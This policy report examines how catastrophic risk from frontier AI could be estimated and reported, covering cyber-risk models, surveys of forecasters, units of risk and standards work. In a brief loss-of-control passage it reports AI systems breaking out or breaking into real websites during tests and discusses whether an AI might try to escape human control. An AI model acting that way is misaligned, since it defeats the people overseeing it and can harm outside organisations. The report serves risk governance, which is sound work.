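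xAI shows why counting numeric thresholds could mislead. Its framework emphasises quantitative benchmarks, yet the Index found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which made them "effectively non-binding". A regulator who asked only for more numbers could end up with more benchmark scores.

### What staff say in public

Some people who work at these companies do give probabilities. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). Hubinger wrote this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

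Anthropic had rated the risk from its own models as "low" a few weeks earlier. The two statements are compatible because they differ in scope. Hubinger's figure covers models from every developer over ten years, including those not yet built, and depends on what governments and companies do in that time. The Risk Report covers only Anthropic's models as of 15 July. However, Hubinger's figure counts only human extinction, which is one of several catastrophes that Anthropic's policy covers.

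Suppose that the field as a whole carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe over a decade, during which developers release 100 frontier models. If every release were equally dangerous and the risks were independent, each would carry a risk of about 0.1 percent. But if the first 90 were harmless and the last ten were equally dangerous, each of those ten would carry about 1 percent. The total is the same in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from it whether the model on the market today carries a risk of 0.1 percent or none.

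A personal probability also comes without the steps behind it, so officials can't correct an input they think is wrong. But they could ask Hubinger and others at Anthropic a narrower question, such as how likely Mythos 5.2 is to contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident within a year. Staff who are willing to estimate the risk from the whole field could presumably try to answer that too.

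## How is a numeric estimate made, and how reliable is it?

Unlike Hubinger, researchers at SaferAI and GovAI have tried to show how they reach their estimates. They build a risk model of the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm and assign a number to each step. Some numbers come from crime records and test results, and others from the opinions of a few specialists. The method works best for cyberattacks, but even there two careful estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of ten.

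### A three-factor example

Take an invented kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Suppose that without AI they attempt 20 attacks a year, that 1 percent succeed, and that each success costs $50 million. By the formula that Anterola and colleagues use, the expected loss is

20 × 0.01 × $50 million = $10 million a year.

Now suppose that Model X draws in more criminals, makes their attempts more likely to work and lets them hit slightly richer companies. With 30 attempts, a 2 percent success rate and $60 million per success, the expected loss is

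30 × 0.02 × $60 million = $36 million a year,

so the marginal risk is $26 million. No single factor more than doubled, but together they made the loss 3.6 times as large.

Errors in the three figures also multiply. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true loss could be as little as $1.3 million ($36 million divided by 27) or as much as $970 million ($36 million times 27). Those extremes require all three errors to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and the threefold range covers 90 percent of the possibilities for each figure, then the 90 percent range for the product is much narrower, roughly $5 million to $240 million. (This assumes a lognormal distribution, in which a figure is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.) But the errors may well not be independent, because an estimator who overrates criminals' skill will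 probably overstate both the number of attempts and the success rate.

Some errors affect the dollar figure more than the ratio. If a successful attack does three times as much damage as the estimator thought, with or without Model X, the marginal risk rises from $26 million to $78 million, but the loss with the model is still 3.6 times the loss without it. An estimator can therefore be roughly right that a model quadruples a risk but badly wrong about the size of that risk, which is what a limit in deaths or dollars depends on.

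### SaferAI's method, step by step

In 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method with the same structure as the example but more factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first built scenarios by combining types of attacker, from hobbyists to the best state hackers, with types of target and methods of attack. They then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. Four cybersecurity experts helped them choose the final nine.

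Next, they split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The first two multiply to give the frequency in the example above. They split the probability of success further, using a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, which includes getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. An attacker must succeed at every tactic that the scenario includes, so the overall probability is

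P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where each term is the chance of completing a tactic after completing the one before. Small improvements at each stage add up quickly. In an invented attack with five stages and a 60 percent chance at each, about 8 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70 percent, about 17 percent do.

The third step is to estimate these factors for a world in which AI doesn't help attackers. The researchers used reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the two or three years before the study, and one specialist reviewed each model. These data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

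In the fourth step, the researchers looked for measurable signs of what an AI system can do. They considered more than 20 hacking benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked Cybench's tasks by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time on each. BountyBench has no such measure, so language models ranked its tasks by difficulty, and an expert checked part of the ranking.

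The fifth step, turning benchmark scores into risk, depends most on judgment. There are no data on how much more often a criminal gang would break into a company if it had a model that could solve a particular puzzle. The researchers therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and estimated again. A single scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months.

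Because of that cost, human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five invented specialists. One human expert then looked through all its answers for implausible ones.

In the last step, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Each run uses the same expert's ranges for every factor, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces a pessimistic total. This partly accounts for correlated errors.

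For counts and dollar amounts, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert says that an attack most likely costs $50 million but could cost anywhere from $10 million to $400 million, the average is about $102 million, twice the best guess. The top of the range therefore has a large effect on the final figure, and it is often the number that experts know least about.

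### What the nine cyber models found

With the best AI available in late 2025, expected yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Phishing emails and diverted invoices | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing logins and selling them | Higher |
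| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a very large power utility | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

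The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the ranges widened. No single factor explained the rise across all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because Claude reasoned that more attempts would attract more police attention.

The two falls are a good reason for caution. Claude explained them by saying that current AI tools would get in the way of highly skilled hackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the effect to Claude often replacing no-AI estimates that had a long upper tail with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the earlier example, an estimator who kept the best guess of $50 million but changed the range to $30–80 million would cut the average from $102 million to about $52 million, which would halve the estimated risk.

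In the scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. After the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than Claude's, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. The researchers acknowledge that the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

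The human experts' estimates also had problems. Experts whose views are far from the group's should normally report more uncertainty, but the correlation between distance from the group and reported uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the starting figure for criminals without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. The group disagreed most about numbers of attackers and dollar amounts, and these disagreements grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

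The choice of benchmarks also weakens the results. The largest rise was for phishing, which depends on deceiving people, a skill neither benchmark tests. The researchers ran their last simulations in October 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then, so what they call current AI is out of date.

They also assumed that defenders don't improve and that no safeguards limit attackers' use of a model's full abilities. They could scale the result down to account for safeguards, much as Anterola and colleagues do for restricted access, but this would require an estimate of how often the safeguards fail.

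Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are average yearly losses, so even accurate ones wouldn't give the probability of a single catastrophe. The researchers concede that people struggle to include rare disasters in an average, and that officials may prefer the probability that losses exceed some amount.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied a narrower subject with a simpler model. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that destroyed or locked data in 2017, at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both used code that the US National Security Agency had written and hackers had leaked. The code broke into widely used software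 without any action by the victim and gave the attacker deep control of the machine. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit" and argue that writing it is much harder than the rest of the work in making a worm.

They then asked how the risk would change if a study found that frontier AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that the model had no safeguards and that its developer had published the weights. Their result is therefore conditional and is not an estimate for any model that a company sells.

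They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and surveyed two groups: cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid them about $700 each on average. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters answered. In the second, in December and January, 13 superforecasters answered again but only 4 experts did. Respondents received a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with each other.

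| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | If AI reaches this level |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | about 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: same question | about 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: same question | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Experts and superforecasters both thought the chance of a $10 billion attack would rise by a factor of three or slightly more. They agreed far less about the chance itself, which the experts put at 41 percent, almost three times the superforecasters' 15 percent. We would expect this pattern if people disagreed about how dangerous the world already is but roughly agreed about what AI would add.

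History provides a weak check on these estimates. From 2009 to 2025 there was one worm of that size, NotPetya, which suggests a yearly chance of about 6 percent. The superforecasters' starting point was close to that, and the experts' was about twice as high. The estimates of total damage look much less accurate. Past data-damaging worms imply about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti found the survey's $10–15 billion implausible. Part of the gap may come from very small probabilities of enormous losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the loss were $5 trillion, that alone would add $5 billion a year, and nobody can reliably tell 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent.

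The study also built up the risk from its parts. For each of five classes of attacker, the authors multiplied the chance that a member could make such a worm by the chance that at least one member would release it. If p₁ to p₅ are the results, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

They multiply this by the damage from an attack, which they put at $1–150 billion, to get the expected loss. In this calculation, AI at the assumed level added roughly $1–10 billion a year to that loss, counting only the first major worm.

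The answers for each part show where people disagreed.

| Median estimate, without further AI progress | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team of ten skilled hackers could write an elite exploit | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| At least one such team would release a worm if it could | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| At least one leading cyber power would release a worm if it could | 3% | 35% | 5% |
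| Chance of at least one attack in a year, calculated from the medians | about 4% | about 38% | about 26% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the study's median answers, while the study's simulations use full ranges. The totals differ ninefold, and the experts' figure is high almost entirely because they thought states such as Russia or China would be fairly willing to release a destructive worm. Individual answers varied even more, with estimates of willingness running from near zero to above 60 percent for every class of attacker.

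Testing an AI model cannot show how willing a state is to release a worm, but intelligence agencies might be able to correct this input.

### Asking about the steps or about the total

Halstead and Righetti asked for the total as well as the parts because neither approach is clearly better. Estimating the parts lets others find the cause of a disagreement, and experts may be better at judging a narrow question than a broad one. But each extra part requires the researcher to make another choice that is hard to scrutinise, and correlated parts amplify errors. Halstead and Righetti therefore limited their own model to three kinds of quantity, while SaferAI's ransomware scenario has ten.

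The model's structure can also be wrong. SaferAI's experts could estimate how likely a gang was to get through each stage of an attack, but the model doesn't account for the imitators a very profitable attack would attract, or for companies improving their defences after heavy losses. An expert asked directly about next year's losses can consider both, though others then can't see how. If the two methods give very different answers, the model may be missing something or the experts may not have thought the question through.

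### Do forecasters agree about larger catastrophes?

Larger surveys ask about AI in general instead of one kind of attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put this at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while members of the public said 35 percent. The superforecasters' estimate was slightly higher than the experts', the reverse of the worm study, so officials can't assume that one group will always see more risk.

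The survey also covered the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1 percent and 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The experts also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one that large occurred.

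In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds for another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12 percent for AI-enabled weapons. Both figures assume efforts to reduce the risks, and without such efforts both exceed 20 percent. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

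The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a 25 percent chance by 2031 to an event that needed only 50 deaths to qualify. The other panel gave a 12 percent chance by 2030 to a far deadlier event from just one category of risk. Both definitions also count $100 billion in damage, so the second panel may have been thinking mainly of economic losses. The two groups may also have different beliefs about the world, or small differences in wording may have changed their answers. A regulator who received a probability from each of five developers would have the same trouble reconciling them.

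### How accurate have the estimates been?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe, because the events haven't happened and the forecast periods haven't ended. Some forecasts of AI progress have reached their end dates, and progress was faster than they predicted.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Both groups expected these abilities in 2030 at the earliest, but according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, later tests indicated that some models already had some of them. By the experts' reasoning,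 the risk may already be well above 0.3 percent, unless safeguards are holding it down. The experts thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back close to 0.3 percent.

The worm survey had the same problem. The median expert expected AI to reach the dangerous level of ability in 2031 or 2032 (the study gives both years), and the median superforecaster expected it two years earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared three months after the last responses. It wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while the company's previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now describe the forecasts as conservative, and they can't rule out that a model of that kind would meet their condition if it were freely available without safeguards.

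A developer's estimate could go wrong in the same way if it depended on a guess about when its models would become dangerous. An estimate based on the abilities of a finished model avoids this problem, but it still depends on an untested link between those abilities and harm.

Cybercrime will provide an early test of that link. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The actual figure will show whether those forecasts were about right, although losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

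Testing the epidemic forecasts would take far longer, because a decade is likely to pass without such an epidemic under either estimate. The chance of a decade without one is 97 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

### Which risks have evidence behind each step?

Murray and colleagues designed their method for all four risks on the EU Code's fixed list but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where the data are best. They don't claim that it works for slow, spreading harms such as disruption of the labour market.

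| Evidence for | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often someone or something tries | Many attacks a year, with failures mostly hidden | No recent attacks, which sets an upper bound | A few break-outs during tests |
| Whether the attempt succeeds | Benchmarks, simulated attacks and past cases | Tests of knowledge and laboratory skill | Games and staged tests |
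| How much harm follows | Loss figures that vary widely between sources | Past epidemics | No precedent |
| Whether the estimate was right | Perhaps a year for common crimes | Decades | Nobody knows how to check |

For cyberattacks, the least reliable part of the estimate is how much AI helps real criminals, because researchers can measure what a model does in a test more easily than what a gang does with it. The estimate is also less reliable for unprecedented attacks, such as a worm that damages tens of millions of machines, than for ordinary fraud.

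For biological attacks, the gaps begin earlier. A researcher can test whether a model helps a student with a laboratory task, but nobody can run a trial of the whole attack. The number of people who would attempt one if they could is also mostly guesswork, which is why Anterola and colleagues gave up on a figure. Researchers can still estimate how much a particular ability would change the odds, as GovAI has done, while holding the number of would-be attackers constant. The resulting ratio is easier to defend than a number of expected deaths.

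For loss of control, the first factor has no obvious meaning. Hackers have motives, but estimators disagree about whether and when an AI system would try to escape human control. The closest thing to a measured frequency is Anthropic's record of three break-ins to real websites in about 141,000 test runs. If developers carried out a million similar runs a year, about 21 would lead to a break-in at that rate. If one break-in in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 2 percent. If one in a million did, it would be 0.002 percent. No existing evidence shows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

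## What unit and format would make estimates comparable?

Halstead and Righetti gave the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage, SaferAI's researchers gave average yearly losses, and surveys of larger disasters have used cut-offs from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity. If each developer reported in a different way, a regulator could not tell whose model was the most dangerous. A common unit would help, but any single number leaves out something important. A short table of the yearly chance of incidents of several sizes leaves out the least, provided that a standard also specifies conditions such as the period covered and the safeguards in place.

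### One model in several units

Suppose that everyone agrees on these invented risks for Model X:

| Deaths in the incident | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of an incident at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0101% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001% |

All three kinds of incident pass the 50-person line in the state laws. If they are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is

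1 − (0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.999999) ≈ 1.01 percent,

and nearly all of that comes from the first row. Expected deaths are 11.1 a year, and about 90 percent of them come from the last row. A developer that reported the chance of passing the line would be describing the 100-death incident, while one that reported expected deaths would mostly be describing the 10-million-death incident.

The unit can change which model looks safer. Suppose Model Y has a 2 percent yearly chance of an incident that kills 100 people and no chance of anything worse. It is about twice as likely as Model X to pass the line, but its expected deaths are 2 a year, less than a fifth of Model X's.

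The unit also affects which safeguards a company would choose. A safeguard that halved the chance of the 100-death incident would cut Model X's chance of passing the line to about 0.5 percent, but would reduce expected deaths only from 11.1 to 10.6. A safeguard that eliminated the 10-million-death incident would reduce expected deaths to 1.1 but leave the chance of passing the line at 1.01 percent. A company that had to report only the chance of passing the line would get no credit for preventing the worst disaster.

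Expected deaths have the opposite weakness, because they depend most on the number supported by the least evidence. If the chance of the worst incident were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, expected deaths would rise from 11.1 to 101.1 a year. Nobody could tell from experience which probability was right. A product that killed 11 people every year in separate accidents would also score 11, almost the same as the lower estimate.

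Regulators of other dangers sometimes use a third unit, individual risk, which is the yearly chance that a particular person dies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes it from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. Spread over about 8.2 billion people, Model X's 11.1 expected deaths give each person a yearly risk of about 1.4 in a billion, more than 700 times lower than the one-in-a-million level that UK nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable. Individual risk works for a power station, where the danger falls mainly on its neighbours, but it would make a 1 percent yearly chance of a mass killing look negligible when the danger is spread across the whole world.

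### Curves of frequency against severity

The last column of the table gives points on a frequency-severity curve, which shows the yearly chance of an incident that kills at least a given number of people. An official can use the curve to calculate both the chance of reaching a given death toll and the expected deaths, but can't reconstruct the curve from only one of those figures.

Regulators can also compare a curve with a limit at each level of severity. One simple limit caps the chance multiplied by the number of deaths at a constant, so the allowed chance falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. If regulators set the constant at 2, Model X would pass at 100 deaths (0.0101 × 100 = 1.01) and at 1,000 deaths (about 0.1), but would fail at 10 million (10). Regulators who consider one disaster with 10,000 deaths worse than a hundred disasters with 100 deaths each could choose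 a steeper limit.

However, curves don't always produce a ranking. Model Y's curve is higher at 100 deaths and Model X's is higher at 1,000 and above, so officials would have to decide which difference matters more. Reporting in any single unit involves the same judgement, but readers can't see it.

Estimates at the far end of the curve are also mostly guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards don't require a single value, and that numbers can compress uncertainty and seem falsely precise, especially when comparing different kinds of risk. Model X's table puts a 1 in 100 chance that might be based on crime records next to a 1 in a million chance based on opinion. A good format would let the developer show what each estimate is based on, or leave a row blank and explain why, as Anterola and colleagues did when they found too little evidence for a figure on biological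 weapons.

### Risk added compared with no release

All these units can express either total risk or marginal (added) risk. Marginal risk is the natural choice for a release decision. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model with published weights adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it warns that a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm may follow. A rival could withdraw its model or tighten its safeguards a month later, while the published weights would stay in circulation.

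Added risk is most misleading when several companies sell similar models. Suppose a gang has a 1 percent chance of carrying out a deadly attack whichever of five models it uses, and no chance without AI. If one developer withheld its model, the gang would use another, so each developer could truthfully report an added risk of zero, even though together they raised the risk by one percentage point.

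Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar test used by European transport regulators, in which a new system must carry no more risk than the existing state of the art. An existing railway is a fairly stable baseline, but the set of available AI models changes every few weeks. Murray and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no ordinary baseline without AI, since there would be no system to lose control of.

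A standard could avoid most of this trouble by requiring two estimates of total risk, one if the company releases the model and one if it doesn't. Readers could subtract one from the other to see how much the release changes the risk, and they would still see the total when the difference was zero.

### Deaths and dollars

Cyberattacks mostly cause financial losses, while pandemics mostly cause deaths. Murray and colleagues suggest choosing the unit to suit the risk, and measure cyber risk in dollars. This is convenient for estimators, but it leaves no common scale for comparing different risks.

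A definition of catastrophe that sets a threshold for casualties or dollar damage implies an exchange rate between them, if the two thresholds are equally bad. The state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion imply $20 million per casualty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* paired a million deaths with $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death, or 200 times less. Neither definition was probably meant to put a price on life, but a regulator who wanted to combine casualties and damage into one figure would have to choose a price.

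The "or" also makes it unclear whether the experts in that study were thinking of deaths or dollars when they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. A severity scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the same problem. It puts deaths, dollars and harms such as loss of privacy in shared bands, and experts had to use the highest band that any of the harms reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore fall in the same top band as a pandemic that killed millions. Separate rows for deaths and dollars would avoid this.

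### Abaluck's event template

Estimates in the same unit still can't be compared if developers estimate different events. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators use AI systems as forecasters. He wants forecasts of AI catastrophes to be as precise as prediction market contracts, which must be specific enough for someone to rule on whether the event happened. His template has five parts, and he fills it in for a hypothetical future OpenAI model, GPT-7.

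| Part | Abaluck's example | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for software developers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The release date, and the risk with those safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | Smaller incidents |
| Horizon | By 1 June 2029 | Later harm from help given before that date |
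| Population | People anywhere in the world | Injuries and economic damage |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for or substantial contributing factor" | Which of the two tests decides a disputed case |

The template is a good model for a reporting form because it requires estimators to state each choice. But it was designed for forecasting one event at a time, and a form for comparing companies would need stricter rules.

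**Period.** A standard should set a fixed period that starts at release. The example would cover 17 months if OpenAI released GPT-7 on 1 January 2028, but 12 if it released the model on 31 May. Abaluck suggests horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months for some forecasts. Converting between periods requires an assumption about how risk changes over time. A 12 percent chance over five years is about 2.5 percent a year if the risk is constant, but if the risk is rising, it is lower than that in the first year and higher in the last.

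Aviation regulators measure risk per hour of flight instead of per calendar year. Their limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues calculate equals one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. A similar unit based on amount of use would suit AI badly, because one conversation with a skilled terrorist can carry more risk than a billion homework questions.

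If developers report risk separately for each model, a company could offer three models that each meet a 1 percent yearly limit, at 0.9 percent each, even though its combined risk was about 2.7 percent. A company that replaced its model every two months could also report Model X's yearly risk of 1.01 percent as about 0.17 percent by counting only the two months it was on the market. A yearly figure for the whole company, with a breakdown by model, would prevent both problems.

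Safety engineers call the risk before safeguards "inherent risk" and the risk after safeguards "residual risk." If one company reports an inherent risk of 5 percent and another reports a residual risk of 1 percent, the second company may still have the more dangerous model but better safeguards. The EU Code already asks signatories for both, and a standard form could list each in its own column.

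If the period an estimate covers started at public release, it would leave out harm like the attacks on outside organisations during this summer's tests. The form could have a separate section for models that a company uses only in-house, with the period starting when staff first use them.

### Adding up risks and companies

Officials will also want a total. For a dashboard that tracks several risks, Abaluck recommends choosing the rule for combining them in advance and gives the largest single risk as a possible headline figure. That rule is easy to apply, but it can greatly understate the total. If the 18 risks in the *Prioritization* study were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the headline would be 10 percent, while the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The true figure would depend on how much the risks overlap. Ziosi and colleagues found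 that developers usually decide whether each risk is acceptable separately, and that their rule for combining risks is implicit or absent.

The same problem arises between companies. If five developers each had a model with Model X's risks, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one incident with more than 50 deaths would be

1 − (1 − 0.0101)^5 ≈ 5 percent.

Suppose five developers each report a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5 percent a year and, if the risk doesn't change, about 40 percent over ten years. But if all five figures describe the same attack by the same gang, the yearly chance is only about 1 percent. From the five reports alone, a regulator could say only that the yearly chance lies between 1 and 5 percent.

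Expected deaths are easier to add, because the five companies' total is 55.5 a year whether or not their incidents are related, as long as the reports don't count the same deaths twice. Whether they double-count depends on the causal test. If the gang used all five models together and each was a "substantial contributing factor", every company would report the full risk and the sum would be five times too high. Under the but-for test, if any one model would have been enough on its own, every company would report zero. A standard could have developers report shared scenarios under a common label, so that officials could count each scenario once. The developers, or a government body, would first have to agree on a list of scenarios. This would be similar to the pooling of capability forecasts that the EU Code's signatories have discussed.

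### How to report uncertainty

In Murray and colleagues' method, the ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty, not variation between events. A standard would have to specify which of these a reported range reflects and what percentage it should cover, since one company's 90 percent range can't be compared with another's 50 percent range.

The choice between reporting a median and a mean matters even more. If the estimators of Model X's worst incident consider probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, and 1 in 100 million equally plausible, the median is 1 in a million but the mean is about 1 in 30,000. Using the mean instead of the median raises expected deaths from this incident alone from 10 to about 337 a year. Two companies with identical beliefs could thus report estimates that differ by a factor of more than 30 because one used the median and the other the mean. The mean is the correct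 choice for calculating expected deaths, but the median is less sensitive to one extreme opinion, so a form could ask for both.

Bands are a simpler option. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihood and severity into bands, each covering an order of magnitude or more. Bands suit estimates that are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and officials could easily compare one band with another. But a company could double its risk without leaving its band, and officials can't add bands up precisely.

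Once these choices are fixed, a report on Model X could fit into a few lines. The figures below are invented. They cover deaths worldwide within 12 months of release, with a 90 percent range in brackets.

| Deaths in one incident | Released without safeguards | Released with safeguards | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 5% | 1% (0.2–4%) | 0.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.05% | 0.01% (0.001–0.1%) | 0.008% |
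| 1 million or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million (1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000) | 1 in 2 million |

The table shows that the safeguards cut the risk fivefold in the first two rows and tenfold in the last, and that release adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths. The last row is little more than a guess. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries from 2027, and software could easily read a table like this.

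### How far standards work has got

Standards bodies began work on several related documents in 2025 and 2026, but none has published a common format for estimates of catastrophic risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks did not share common terms or structure. It also found that the existing standards for AI risk management predated general-purpose AI.

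The most directly relevant project is a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. INCITS, an accredited US standards committee for information technology, invited participants to help write it in June 2026, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The framework will cover the whole process of risk management, so it could include a format for estimates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports the work, so the companies that would have to report estimates may have a strong influence on it.

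The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets. The drafts were open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). After more rounds of comment, NIST plans to pass the draft to a standards organisation, which could turn it into a voluntary standard. Someone who wanted a field for the probability of catastrophe could propose one during NIST's comment rounds or to the standards organisation.

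The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent their members a draft standard called *AI Risk Management* (2026) in May. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expected the first harmonised standards under the AI Act in 2026 and would then review them for official recognition. For general-purpose models, however, the Commission points companies to the Code of Practice, which calls for estimates but leaves their format open. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to present these estimates.

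International work has concentrated on testing. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore has proposed a standard for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and that delegates from more than 35 national bodies considered it in April. Common tests would make one input to the estimates more comparable, but two companies with the same test score could still assume very different numbers of attackers.

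A common form exists for reporting harm that has already happened. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, and the Commission produced it less than four months after the final text of the Code. A regulator could therefore create a form for risk estimates without waiting for the standards committees.

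## Do companies understate risks they report themselves?

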